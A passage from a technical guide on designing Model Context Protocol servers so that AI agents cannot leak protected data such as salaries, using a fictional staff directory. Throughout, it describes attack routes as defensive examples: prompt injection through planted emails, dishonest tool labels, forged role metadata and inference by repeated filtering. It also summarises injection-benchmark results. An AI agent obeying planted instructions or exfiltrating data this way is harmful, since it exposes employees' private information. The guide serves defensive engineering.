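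As a compromise, the maintainers made every annotation a hint, told hosts to distrust hints by default, and let each host decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for the official Java SDK, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

The new proposals do not ensure that a client can rely on the labels, because the server's developer would still write them. gyorgy argues that the proposals let honest developers provide more information but do not make dishonest ones easier to detect.

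Supporters mostly accept this, but reply that many servers come from a known source. A company that runs its own directory server behind a login has good reason to trust its labels. Hungerford and colleagues suggest that a host could use such labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, or give them to a *policy engine*, a program that checks each call against a list of rules. One of their example rules blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. They argue that the labels need not be perfect if the policy engine also has other evidence.

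Labels from different tools are also more useful together. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone, but not alongside one that can post to the internet. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* argues that trustworthy labels would let a company write rules about such combinations without assuming the worst about every tool. The argument is sound, though Stacklok is a vendor in this market.

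The best argument for labels is that many leaks involve no dishonest party. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), who built a test called MCPHunt, describe how an agent can carry login details from one server to another while doing its job, even when each permission it uses is harmless on its own. Every party there would be willing to label its data correctly, and a host could use the labels to stop the transfer.

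In practice, though, most hosts trust any server once someone has installed it, according to Hungerford and colleagues. The payroll manager's host would then give the chart company's labels the same weight as the directory's.

### Hints and contracts

Hungerford and colleagues distinguish hints from contracts to decide how far to rely on a label. A *hint* informs a decision and should still be useful if some servers get it wrong, whereas a *contract* enforces a decision and fails if the information is false. They argue that any information that must be true to be useful belongs in the authorization layer, the connection or the running system, not in an annotation.

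Some of the directory's rules work well as hints and others don't:

| Rule | Hint or contract? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the payroll manager before sending anything outside after a salary lookup | Hint | A missing label means one missing prompt |
| Clerks may not receive colleagues' salaries | Contract | A missing label would disclose a salary |
| The assistant may never send salaries to the chart company | Contract | A false label would let them out |
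| Only finance may change an approval limit | Contract | A script can ignore every label |

SEP-1913 can be useful for the prompt in the top row, but for the rule about the chart company, Hungerford and colleagues would recommend network controls or a sandbox.

The same label can also go from being a hint to being a contract as people come to depend on it. This happens if the company removes its other checks because the host "already handles sensitive data", even though nobody has made the label more reliable.

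### Dishonest labels

The rule about private data and open-world tools depends on labels from two companies with different incentives to label honestly. The directory's owner wants to protect its salaries and gains nothing by labelling them as harmless. The chart company, if it wants the salaries, can set `openWorldHint` to false and pass its tool off as internal. The host would then allow the call, even though the directory had labelled the salaries correctly.

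The host should ignore what a server declares about itself. Instead, the host's owner can keep a list of tools that may receive private data and treat every other tool as untrusted. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, observes that MCP doesn't specify which servers a host may use or at what sensitivity, and proposes an extension that lets the host admit a server and limit the tools it may use.

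A dishonest server could also overstate how sensitive its data is. If an outside weather service labelled its forecasts as high and private, the host would stop every later outside call in that conversation, because the conversation's sensitivity level never falls. This is more a nuisance than a leak, but it could train users to click "approve". A host could ignore high labels from servers it doesn't trust, but it would then ignore the correct ones too.

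### Honest mistakes

None of this helps if the company's own developer chooses the wrong label. Suppose a developer annotates `get_employee` based on the directory page. Nothing on the page looks sensitive, so the developer sets `sensitiveHint` to low, but the result still contains the salary that the page hides. Because the server belongs to the company, the host accepts the label and lets the agent send the record to the chart company.

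If the company that owns the server is honest but declares a wrong sensitivity label by mistake, investigating the company would not reveal the error. A digital signature would not reveal it either, because it would only prove that the label came from the company.

Even good developers miss labels. In *Add open world hints for tools*, omgitsads proposed adding `openWorldHint` to tools in GitHub's own MCP server that return user-written text, so that hosts could warn people that the text might be untrustworthy. A host that applied the cautious default would already have treated those tools as open-world, but not every host applies it.

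A missing sensitivity label would be harder to handle. If hosts treated unlabelled data as highly sensitive, almost every existing server would trigger constant prompts. If they treated it as harmless, a forgotten label would expose the salary. The directory's owner should therefore have the server set the labels automatically rather than rely on each developer to remember them. The server can use the classifications attached to the database columns and give each result the strictest class among its fields, as for a value derived from several sources. A result with only a name and an office would get a low label, and adding the salary would raise it to high without anyone editing the tool's definition. The owner can test this by creating a fictitious employee with a salary of 255, calling every tool that might return it, and rejecting the release if the number appears in a result without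 a high label.

Dumbris, who develops a proxy that sits between agents and servers, suggests a proxy could also infer missing labels by detecting data that looks sensitive. This would probably work for Maureen Tait's national ID number, which has a recognisable format. It would be much less reliable for her salary, which is just the number 31.

Correcting the label does not remove the salary from the result. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system for authorizing agents' actions in which an application can relabel a confidential report as public only after a step that selects approved fields, and warns that changing a label does not remove secret content. When a clerk looks up Maureen Tait's office, the server should never send the salary, even with a high label so that the clerk's host handles it carefully.

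## How should a server keep protected fields out of reach?

The directory server can omit Maureen Tait's salary from a clerk's result only if it can identify the caller as a clerk. Currently, `get_employee` takes a name and returns the same record to every caller. The redesign therefore first establishes the caller's identity, then changes what each of the three tools accepts and returns.

### Establishing who is calling

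When a user signs in, a login service gives the host an access token, which the host sends with each request. The server checks the token's signature and expiry date, then reads the user's identity from it. The Model Context Protocol also requires the server to check that the login service issued the token for that server. Otherwise, a token that Maureen Tait gave to a calendar app might also give access to the staff directory.

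The Model Context Protocol's *Require authorization*, a guide for TypeScript servers, shows how to verify callers. The developer writes a function that checks a token, and the software kit runs it before each request. If the token is missing or expired, the caller gets a 401 error and the tool never runs. If the token is valid, the tool can read the verified caller from `ctx.http.authInfo`. The directory can then look up that person's department in HR's records.

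`ctx.http` is undefined when the server runs as a local program, because there is no web request. A tool that cannot identify the caller should return no protected fields. If the code skips the check in this case, anyone who starts the server locally would get the whole record.

Nothing else in a request proves who sent it. Under the July 2026 revision, each request includes a `_meta` object in which the client describes itself. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Akamai that attackers could add false entries to this object to gain privileges. A clerk's script could easily include this one:

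```json
{ "_meta": { "com.example/role": "payroll" } }
```

Akamai also warned about requests whose headers and body don't match. Suppose a gateway checks the employee number in a header, but the tool uses the number in the body. A script could put a permitted number in the header and a colleague's in the body. The gateway has to check the same value that the tool will use.

### One lookup, before and after

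The caller's rights alone should not determine what a tool returns. The payroll manager may read salaries, but doesn't need one to find out where Maureen Tait sits. Each result should contain only the fields that are on both of these lists:

```text
fields returned = fields the tool needs ∩ fields the caller may read
```

The symbol ∩ means "in both". In code, the second list is a set of rules taken from the classification, one for each field:

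```javascript
const everyone = () => true;
const selfOrPayroll = (caller, person) =>
  caller.id === person.id || caller.dept === "payroll";

const mayRead = {
  name: everyone,
  job_title: everyone,
  office: everyone,
  approval_limit: everyone,
  salary: selfOrPayroll,
  national_id: selfOrPayroll,
  manager_notes: (caller, person) =>
    caller.id === person.manager_id
};

function select(caller, person, toolFields) {
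  const result = {};
  for (const field of toolFields) {
    if (mayRead[field]?.(caller, person)) {
      result[field] = person[field];
    }
  }
  return result;
}
```

Each rule depends on both the caller and the person in the record, because Maureen Tait may read her own salary but not a colleague's. The function works as an *allowlist*. It copies only permitted fields into an empty result, so a new column stays out of every result until someone writes a rule for it and adds it to a tool.

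The old definition of `get_employee` had no output schema and did not forbid extra arguments. The new one does both jobs:

```json
{
  "name": "get_employee",
  "description": "Look up a colleague's job, office and approval limit.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "employee": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["employee"],
    "additionalProperties": false
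  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "name": { "type": "string" },
      "job_title": { "type": "string" },
      "office": { "type": "string" },
      "approval_limit": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["name", "job_title", "office", "approval_limit"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A clerk who looked up Maureen Tait used to get all seven fields of her record, including her salary, national ID number and manager's notes. The result now has four:

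```json
{
  "name": "Maureen Tait",
  "job_title": "Purchasing clerk",
  "office": "Leeds",
  "approval_limit": 2000
}
```

The approval limit stays, even though the directory page doesn't show it, because all staff may read it.

*Broken Object Property Level Authorization* recommends selecting properties individually in this way and avoiding generic functions such as `to_json()`, which convert a whole object. It also suggests checking each response against a schema as an extra layer of protection. The server should run this check before sending the result, because a host that detects an unexpected salary has already received it. The output schema covers only `structuredContent`, so the developer must also build the text in `content` from the selected fields, not the original record.

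A tool could also let the agent name the fields it wants, as the database tool in *PrivacyPeek* does. This would save space in the context, but the server should use the agent's list only to narrow the result, so that an asterisk never returns more than `select` allows.

### Pay data in a panel

Payroll staff still need to see salaries, and Maureen Tait is allowed to see her own. The classification keeps salaries out of the model's context, so the company can show them in a panel that calls a new app-only tool, `get_pay`. The tool runs the same `select` function with `salary` and `national_id` as its fields.

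The server has to make the same checks with or without the app-only label. If a clerk's script calls `get_pay` for Maureen Tait, only the server can refuse the call.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a guide for servers with panels, applies the same token checks to tools that a panel calls. It also recommends that each protected tool check for a verified caller itself, in case someone misconfigures the check in front of it. In the guide's example, the developer lists the protected tools, and the server accepts calls to all other tools without a token. The staff directory should instead list the tools that need no login, if there are any. If a developer forgets to list a new tool, the server will then require a login for it, so the mistake leads to a user complaint instead of a leak.

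The server must also check that a signed-in user is allowed to see the requested data. The guide's banking example passes the caller's verified ID and the requested account number to the function that fetches a balance. That function must still check that the account belongs to the caller, or any signed-in customer could read anyone's balance.

### Filters, sorting and counts

The old `find_employees` let anyone filter by salary or approval limit and returned up to 200 people by default. For most staff, the new input schema is shorter:

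```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": { "type": "string" },
    "job_title": { "type": "string" },
    "office": { "type": "string" },
    "max_results": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 1,
      "maximum": 20,
      "default": 10
    }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The office is now ordinary text, so the schema no longer mentions the unannounced one in Cardiff.

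Finance staff are allowed to filter by approval limit, so they need a version of the tool with that parameter. The TypeScript kit passes the verified caller to the function that sets up the server for each request. That function can then register different tools for different people. The tool must still check that the caller is allowed to use each filter when a call arrives, because a clerk could copy the longer schema from someone in finance.

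The server can't reuse `mayRead` for this check. Maureen Tait may read her own salary, and a server that therefore let her filter by salary would let her work out everyone else's in eight questions each. Filters need rules of their own that depend only on the caller:

```javascript
const mayFilter = {
  name: everyone,
  job_title: everyone,
  office: everyone,
  approval_limit: caller => caller.dept === "finance"
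};
```

The server should check every filter and sort key against this list and refuse the whole request if any of them fails. It should then write the database query itself, using only the names it has checked. Strapi exposed password-reset tokens because it forwarded a filter without checking it.

Salary is left off the list even for payroll, because if the payroll manager's agent could filter by salary, the model could infer roughly what people earn from the names in the result. A salary search for payroll belongs in the panel with `get_pay`.

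The default sort order can also reveal a protected field. If the server sorts by salary and stops after ten names, a clerk who lists the Leeds staff learns who the ten best-paid people are. Sorting by name avoids this.

Counts need the same treatment as lists. *Trident* (2026), a design in which one model plans the work and another reads the data, puts a number on what such answers can disclose. It measures each answer with a limited range in bits:

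```text
capacity = log2(number of possible values)
```

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a salary between 0 and 255 carries eight, and a count from 0 to 200 carries up to about 7.7, though a real count usually reveals less. *Trident* also counts one bit for whether a query or tool call succeeded.

Error messages can also reveal protected information. Suppose the directory has a `get_manager_notes` tool for line managers, and a clerk calls it for Maureen Tait. If the reply is "access denied" when notes exist and "no notes found" when they don't, the clerk learns whether Maureen's manager has written anything about her. The server should check permission before it looks for the notes, so that the clerk gets the same refusal either way.

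### Changing an office without changing a limit

`update_profile` accepted an employee's name, an office and an approval limit. Its replacement for ordinary staff, `update_my_office`, has a single parameter:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "office": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["office"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The old request, which moved Maureen Tait to York and raised her limit to £90,000, would now fail:

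```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Unknown arguments: employee, approval_limit. Nothing was changed."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

Some servers silently ignore arguments they don't recognise. This also protects the limit, but the model might then tell Maureen Tait that her limit had gone up. If the server refuses the request instead, the model can correct it and the company can log it as a possible attack. The server should refuse the whole request, including the change of office, so that nobody has to work out which half succeeded.

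The server takes the caller's identity from the token, so the `employee` parameter is gone. The agent toolkit LangChain supports the same approach inside the agent's own program. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* warns that letting the model control a user ID may create a security risk. In its example, a user with the ID "cobb" says they like tigers and wolves. The model's call contains the two animals but not the user ID, which the program adds separately.

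In Python, a developer can mark a parameter as injected:

```python
@tool
def update_my_office(
    office: str,
    user_id: Annotated[str, InjectedToolArg],
) -> str:
    """Change the office in the user's own record."""
    return directory.set_office(user_id, office)
```

According to LangChain's *InjectedToolArg*, the toolkit leaves such parameters out of the schema it sends to the model and fills them in when the tool runs. The model receives only the `office` parameter, so text planted in an email cannot make it specify a different employee.

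This protects against the model but not against a direct caller. If `set_office` sends `user_id` to the directory server as an ordinary argument, a script can call the server directly with any ID. The server should still get the identity from the token.

The mechanism has also caused some trouble in practice. In the LangChain forum thread *How to use InjectedToolArg in AgentExecutor*, a developer tried two suggested ways of passing in a user's token before a third worked. CodSpeed, a performance-testing service, records a LangChain fix for a bug affecting schemas that forbid extra fields. LangChain had checked the arguments before removing the injected values, so these schemas rejected them. A developer who hit this bug might have allowed extra fields again, which would have brought back the original problem.

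If several companies (*tenants*) share one copy of the directory software, the server should take the company's identity from the token too. A `company_id` parameter would let an agent at one company request another company's staff records. Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, a security company's account of OWASP's advice, includes strict separation of users in shared systems.

Approval limits are harder to protect because the classification requires a person in finance to supply the figure. The Model Context Protocol lets a server respond to a call by asking for more input, which the host then requests from the user. But the answer comes back through the host, so the server can't confirm that a person typed it. It is safer to offer no tool for changing limits. Finance can keep its form on a separate service that accepts only tokens issued for that service, so the agent's token would not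 work there even if an attacker persuaded the agent to try.

### Whose authority does the agent carry?

All these rules require the server to identify the person each request is for. But many companies connect an assistant to their data through a *service account*, a login that belongs to a program, so every request reaches the database under the same name. If payroll staff use the assistant, the account must be able to read salaries, and the database cannot stop a clerk from reading them through the same assistant.

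*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical HR assistant with access to the full employee database. When it answers a question about benefits, it includes the chief executive's home address or salary details. The paper attributes the leak to poorly configured output filters. The unrestricted access seems the more basic fault, since a filter has to recognise every sensitive value in every answer.

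The company can choose between four arrangements. In the table, "the agent's own" means an account with no access to pay.

| Authority | A clerk asks for a colleague's salary | A planted email tells the payroll manager's agent to fetch salaries |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | Server sends it | Server sends them |
| The user's | Server refuses | Server sends them |
| The agent's own | Server refuses | Server refuses |
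| The user's, limited to what the agent may also do | Server refuses | Server refuses, if the agent has no access to pay |

Giving an agent its own account works well for a job that runs overnight with no user, such as checking that every employee has an office. But an assistant with its own account gives all its users the same access, so a line manager could read notes only if every other user could too.

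The last arrangement is usually the best. The company can implement it with *scopes*, which are named permissions attached to a token. The assistant that reads the payroll manager's email would have a token without the scope `pay:read`, so `get_pay` would reject its requests even though the manager is allowed to see pay. The payroll panel would run in a separate assistant that has this scope and cannot read email. The field rules are still necessary, because Maureen Tait's token may include `pay:read` so that she can see her own salary, and `select` must withhold everyone else's.

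The user's identity can also get lost between systems, for example if the directory server fetches salaries from a separate payroll system. To preserve it, the directory server can exchange the user's token at the login service for a new one that names the same user and works only for the payroll system. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids forwarding the original token, partly because the payroll system's logs could then show the wrong source for the request.

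In May 2026, the protocol did not explicitly support this exchange. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) pointed to an open request for that support and described companies as improvising. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among the maintainers' priorities.

A server can check field access itself and connect to the database through a shared account. This works as long as every tool goes through the check, but a single tool that skips it exposes the whole table. The MCP Security Standard's *MCP-AUTHZ-01 — OAuth Token Delegation*, a community draft, calls for evidence that the server uses the user's credentials for backend operations. Using those credentials takes more work to set up, but the database can then catch the server's mistakes.

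### What the redesign costs

The directory now has six tools instead of three, and finance and HR have their own forms. Someone has to maintain them all and update the rules in `mayRead` and `mayFilter` whenever the classification changes.

Removing `salary` from the `get_employee` result will break existing software that reads it there, such as a payroll page, which will show a blank instead. OpenAI advises developers to keep published tool names and schemas compatible with earlier versions. The company can add `get_pay` first, move the payroll page to it, and then remove the salary from the old result. Clerks shouldn't keep receiving salaries in the meantime, so if `get_employee` has to keep the field for a while, the server can return it only to payroll.

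Omitting a field can cause errors. The Model Context Protocol requires a structured result to match the tool's output schema. If an old schema lists `salary` as required, a host may reject a result without it, and the clerk will not get the office either. The developer should make the field optional during the changeover. Returning zero would satisfy the schema, but the model might report that Maureen Tait's salary is zero.

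Agents will also fail at some tasks they used to complete. A manager's agent that plans next month's rota now has to call `get_manager_notes` as well as `get_employee`, and may not make the extra call. A refusal message that points to the right source, such as "Pay information is available in the payroll panel", can reduce these failures without revealing anyone's pay.

### Hiding tools as a second layer

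Hiding tools from the model can still help. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tests a system that shows an agent a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step has authorized it. For example, the agent can't see `send_email` while it summarises a message, and when it replies to one, it sees the tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

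They built a set of 100 imitation tools and planted instructions in the emails and files that the agent read. They first used a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever it could see the tool:

| Tools the agent could see | Planted instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All tools | 100% |
| Tools that matched keywords in the task | 100% |
| Tools it had enough information to run | 75% |
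| The next tool needed, whatever its risk | 25% |
| The next tool needed, with risky ones hidden until authorized | 0% |

They then repeated the last two conditions with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model scored 25% in the first of these and 0% in the second.

The design nearly guarantees the zero, because an agent cannot call a tool that the host won't run. The identical scores for all seven models also suggest that the test measured which tools were visible more than how the models behaved. Iyer and Babu assume the attacker cannot call tools directly and the host blocks any call to a hidden tool. Their system doesn't stop harmful arguments to a tool the agent is allowed to use, so it would not have protected the approval limit in `update_profile`. With a badly chosen setting, it also blocked half the tasks that needed a risky tool.

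Hiding fields therefore works well for the payroll manager's agent, which has rights that an attacker could misuse, but it doesn't stop a clerk from requesting those fields with a script.

### Testing the result

The company can start by comparing three things: what the page shows, what the schemas mention and what the server actually returns. For a clerk looking up a colleague, the original directory gives this table:

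| Field | On screen | In a schema | In a raw result | May the clerk read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `office` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `approval_limit` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `salary` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| `national_id` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `manager_notes` | No | No | Yes | No |

If the raw result contains a field the clerk isn't allowed to read, the server is leaking that field. A protected field in an input schema needs checking, because the clerk may be able to filter by it or set it.

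Next, the tester adds a fake employee to a test copy of the database and puts a distinctive marker in each protected field, such as "marker-notes-7f3a" in the manager's notes. They call every tool as a clerk and search the complete responses, including `_meta` and error messages, for the markers. They should also search the logs and look for encoded copies of the markers, including in Base64, the encoding found in Missouri's web pages.

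To check whether a salary leaks, a tester can use two copies of the database that differ only in the fictitious employee's salary, say 20 in one and 200 in the other. Logged in as a clerk, the tester makes the same calls to both. Apart from details such as timestamps, the responses should be identical. Any difference in the names, their order, the count or an error message means the salary affects something the clerk can see. This test is better than searching the responses for a marker salary such as 255, because that number could appear for other reasons and the search would miss a filter or sort order that depends on the salary.

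The tester should make these calls without a model, since a well-behaved model might never send the dangerous ones. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK* shows how to do this by hand in MCP Inspector or with a short script:

```javascript
const result = await client.callTool({
  name: "find_employees",
  arguments: { office: "Leeds", salary_at_least: 128 }
});
```

The script should connect over the network with a clerk's token, because a local connection may have no verified caller to check. These requests cover the main rules:

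| Request from a clerk | Correct response |
|---|---|
| `get_employee` for the test employee | The four permitted fields |
| `get_pay` for the test employee | A refusal |
| `find_employees` with a salary filter or sort | A refusal, with no names or count |
| `update_my_office` with an approval limit | A refusal, and no change in the database |
| `update_my_office` with a colleague's name | A refusal, and no change in the database |
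| Any tool, with "payroll" as the role in `_meta` | The same response as without it |
| Any tool, with a token for a different server | A 401 error |

The tester should then repeat the calls as a second clerk, a line manager and the payroll manager. Some of these calls should succeed. A server that refused everyone would pass every test in the table except the first, but payroll could not do its job.

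Finally, the tester connects the same server to each host that the company uses and asks the model to repeat any markers it can see. A clerk's results should be safe in every host, because the server never sends the protected fields. For the payroll manager, the company relies on the host to keep `get_pay` away from the model, so those results may not be safe everywhere. In a hands-on test, modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Apps in Practice* found that a server sent the same tool list, including the details of its panels, whether or not the client supported panels. The tester should therefore include at least one host that doesn't support them. If that host's model can see `get_pay` in its tool list, the server should stop offering the tool to hosts that don't support panels.

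## How can an agent use a value without disclosing it?

The server's allowlist keeps Maureen Tait's salary away from clerks, but some tasks need it. Suppose she applies for a mortgage and asks payroll to confirm her income to the lender. The payroll manager tells the assistant to send the letter. The letter has to state her salary of £31,000, but the assistant can send it without reading that figure.

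The simplest design is a tool called `send_income_letter` that takes an employee's name and a lender. The server looks up the salary, writes it into a standard letter and sends the letter, so the salary never passes through the model. This works if one program holds the salary and sends the letter. If a separate service sends the company's letters, the agent has to pass something from the program that holds the salary to that service.

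### A reference in place of the salary

That something can be an *opaque reference*, a meaningless token that stands for a value. The letter would then take seven steps:

1. The payroll manager asks the assistant to send the letter.
2. The assistant asks the directory server for a reference to Maureen Tait's salary.
3. The server checks that the manager may read her salary and that she has requested the letter. It stores a record of what the reference is for, and returns a random token.
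4. The assistant passes the token to the letter service.
5. The letter service sends the token to the directory server, which checks its record and returns the salary.
6. The letter service writes £31,000 into the letter and sends it to the lender.
7. The assistant receives a short confirmation that doesn't include the letter's text.

The assistant's call in step 4 might look like this:

```json
{
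  "name": "send_letter",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "mortgage_lender",
    "body": "Maureen Tait earns {salary} a year.",
    "values": { "salary": "ref_q8ZrT2vLx0WmK4sYb7NcPd" }
  }
}
```

If the model also filled in the organisation-chart company's `salary` parameter, the company would receive the token, which it is not allowed to exchange for the salary.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent system built around such references. It stresses that a reference is neither a hash of the secret nor an encrypted copy of it, so nobody could recover the salary by trying all 256 possibilities.

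### What to bind the reference to

Alexander (2026) warns in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that reference tokens leak into chat logs, copied text and the prompts of other agents. The Model Context Protocol's draft security guidance therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a token as proof of identity. It recommends that servers store each token under the user ID from the caller's verified login and reject it if anyone else presents it.

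In Ma and Schmid's system, each reference is tied to five things. The right-hand column applies them to the payroll letter.

| The reference is tied to | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The user | A clerk copies it from a shared chat and uses it |
| The session | A malicious email read the next day makes the agent use it again |
| An expiry time | Someone finds it in an old log and it still works |
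| The version of the record | Her salary changes after the manager approves the letter, and the lender gets a figure nobody approved |
| The permitted destinations | The agent sends her salary to an attacker |

MCP no longer has sessions, so the company would have to define its own, perhaps one for each letter.

Restricting the destination matters most for the payroll manager's agent, because an attacker who steers that agent acts as the right user in the right session and can use the reference before it expires. The directory server must therefore release the salary only to the letter service, and the letter service must send it only to the approved lender.

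A refusal shouldn't reveal anything either. *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* (Madabhushi, 2026) gives the example of a shopping cart server that replies "not found or unavailable" whether the cart doesn't exist or belongs to someone else.

MCP has no special type for references. Alexander describes them as a way of designing tools, and the host treats a reference as an ordinary string, so it might delete one when shortening a long conversation. The model might also copy a reference incorrectly, which would make the letter fail without disclosing a salary.

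A reference protects one value, but an attacker could change something else in the call. Ma and Schmid address this by requiring approval of the exact request. In their example, an agent tries to email an invoice to an approver. A policy program checks the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, and ties its approval to a fingerprint of that request. A separate program, the only one that can send email, recalculates the fingerprint before it fetches the invoice. If the agent has changed the recipient since the approval, the fingerprints differ and the program doesn't send the email.

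Tests of the system used GPT-4o mini and three benchmarks. On AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 0.64% of the time, compared with 31.48% for an unprotected agent. On a benchmark of leaks through answers and internal messages, the leak rate fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. However, the agent completed fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks, 60.82% instead of 70.10%. GPT-4o mini is a small and fairly old model, so a current one might have a smaller drop in completed tasks. The protection depends on the company having classified its fields correctly, because the system creates references only for data it recognises as sensitive.

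### When the model needs to know something about the value

A reference to Maureen Tait's salary doesn't help when the payroll manager asks whether she earns enough for a £150,000 mortgage, because the model can't compare the reference with a number.

One solution is to let trusted software do the comparison. In *AOHP* (2026), which builds protection for agents into the operating system, a program called the vault executor can format, compare, check or combine hidden values for the agent. If the result is still sensitive, the agent receives another placeholder. This would work well for adding a bonus to a salary. Comparisons are riskier. If the agent could choose any number and learn whether the salary was at least that much, the eight-question attack would work again. The company could offer one fixed comparison, such as whether the salary meets the lender's published minimum, and allow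 it once per application.

Another solution is to give the model a summary. Ma and Schmid's system sends one with each reference, and their invoice summary includes the vendor, the amount and the due date. That is sensible for an invoice, but a similar summary of Maureen Tait's pay would disclose her salary. A summary can include up to eight fields, and her whole directory record has only seven, so the company would need a rule that excludes the salary.

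The model also needs to know what kind of value a reference stands for. *SlotGuard* (2026) explains that replacing a file's location with the word "PATH" removes details an agent needs to plan its next call, such as the file's type. *SlotGuard* instead uses labelled placeholders that still look like usable values.

How much text to replace matters even more. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, tested this on questions about hospital records. The agent learned from examples of earlier queries, some of which contained patients' identifiers. Without protection, a private value reached the remote model in 78.50% of trials. Replacing only the private words reduced this to 1.00% or less, about the same as replacing whole fields, and left the agent far more able to do its work:

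| Remote model | Tasks completed, whole fields replaced | Tasks completed, only private words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.33% | 84.17% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.17% | 76.83% |

A salary is a single number, so replacing the whole field hides nothing else. Replacing all of the manager's notes, however, would hide the line about part-time hours from an agent planning the rota. Software could replace only a remark about an illness, but it would have to find the remark first. In a second test, on shopping searches, the software that picked out private words left some exposed in 7.11% and 12.00% of trials with the two models, compared with 0.67% when it replaced whole fields.

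The shopping test also shows why the letter service shouldn't return the finished letter in step 7. When Li and colleagues hid values on the way to the model but left tool results unchanged, private values reached the model in up to 22.67% of trials.

References can reveal a little because, as Li and colleagues note, the model can count them and tell when two are the same. If the directory issued the same reference for equal salaries, an agent could find out which employees earn the same amount, so the server should issue a new reference for each lookup.

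A reference keeps the salary private but doesn't make the letter correct. A model that wrote "{salary} a month" would give the lender a false income, and it couldn't detect the error without seeing the figure. A fixed template is safer, and the payroll manager can check the finished letter in a panel that the model can't read.

### Secrets that the user types

Sometimes the user supplies the protected value. Suppose the letter service needs the payroll manager's password for the lender's website. If the manager types the password into the chat, it enters the model's context.

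In MCP, *elicitation* is a server's request for information from the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the current specification, describes two modes. In *form mode*, the host displays a form and sends the user's answers to the server. In *URL mode*, the user opens a web page and gives the information directly to the server. Because the host can read answers given in form mode, servers must use URL mode to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials.

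A URL-mode request contains an explanation and an address:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "url",
    "url": "https://letters.example.com/connect-lender",
    "message": "Sign in to the lender's website to continue."
  }
}
```

The host must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it. It must also open the page so that neither the host nor the model can read what the user types. The server stores the password under the user's verified identity and uses it in later calls without sending it to the host.

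The host sends back only `"action": "accept"`, which means the user agreed to open the page, not that they finished. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the July 2026 revision removed the message that signaled to the host when the user was done. The host now repeats the original tool call, and the server checks whether it has what it needs.

The specification describes an attack in which Alice starts a request and tricks Bob into opening her link. Bob signs in, thinking he is connecting his own account, and the server attaches his account to Alice's. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the page is the person who started the request, for instance by comparing the account signed in on the page with the one used for the tool call. The link's address also must not contain personal data or work as a login by itself.

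The specification bans form mode only for secrets that grant access or authorise transactions. Maureen Tait's salary does neither, so a server that asked for it in a form would probably comply. The choice should still follow the company's own classification, which keeps salaries out of the model's context, so URL mode is better.

URL mode could also make changing approval limits safer, because finance staff would type the figure on a separate page instead of sending it through the host. An agent that controls the user's browser might still fill in the page, so staff should open it in a browser the agent can't use.

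Not every host supports URL mode, which dates from November 2025. With each request, a host declares which modes it supports, and an empty declaration means it supports only form mode. If a host doesn't support URL mode, the server should refuse the task instead of asking for the password in a form.

### Labels that follow each value

References work for fields the company has planned for. *Information-flow control* applies similar protection to everything an agent handles. It labels each value and calculates new labels for anything derived from it. These labels belong to individual values, whereas the labels proposed for MCP would accumulate over a conversation.

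Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system with two kinds of label. The *confidentiality* label can list who may read a value. When the agent combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result. For the directory, where lenders may receive salaries but not office locations, this gives:

```text
readers(salary)        = {Tait, payroll, lender}
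readers(office)        = {Tait, payroll, other staff}
readers(both together) = {Tait, payroll}
```

FIDES would therefore stop a letter to the lender that mentioned both her salary and her office. The *integrity* label records whether a value comes from a trusted source. Any value based partly on untrusted data, such as an outside email, is also untrusted.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against two main rules. A call with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if neither the decision to make it nor its arguments depend on untrusted data. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. A company can require either rule or both.

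FIDES avoids many unnecessary refusals by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model the variable's name. For the payroll letter, the calls might be:

```text
get_pay(employee="Maureen Tait")         → #get_pay_0
send_letter(to=lender, salary=#get_pay_0)
```

FIDES looks up the variable, checks that the lender may read the salary, and passes 31 to the letter service. If a planted email persuaded the agent to name a different recipient, the second rule would block the call because the attacker isn't on the salary's list of permitted readers.

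The model can open a variable if it has to, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, which restricts later calls. It can also send a question to a second, isolated model with no tools. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, so instructions planted in an email can have little influence on what happens next. For example, the isolated model could report whether an email asks for an income letter without passing on any of the email's text.

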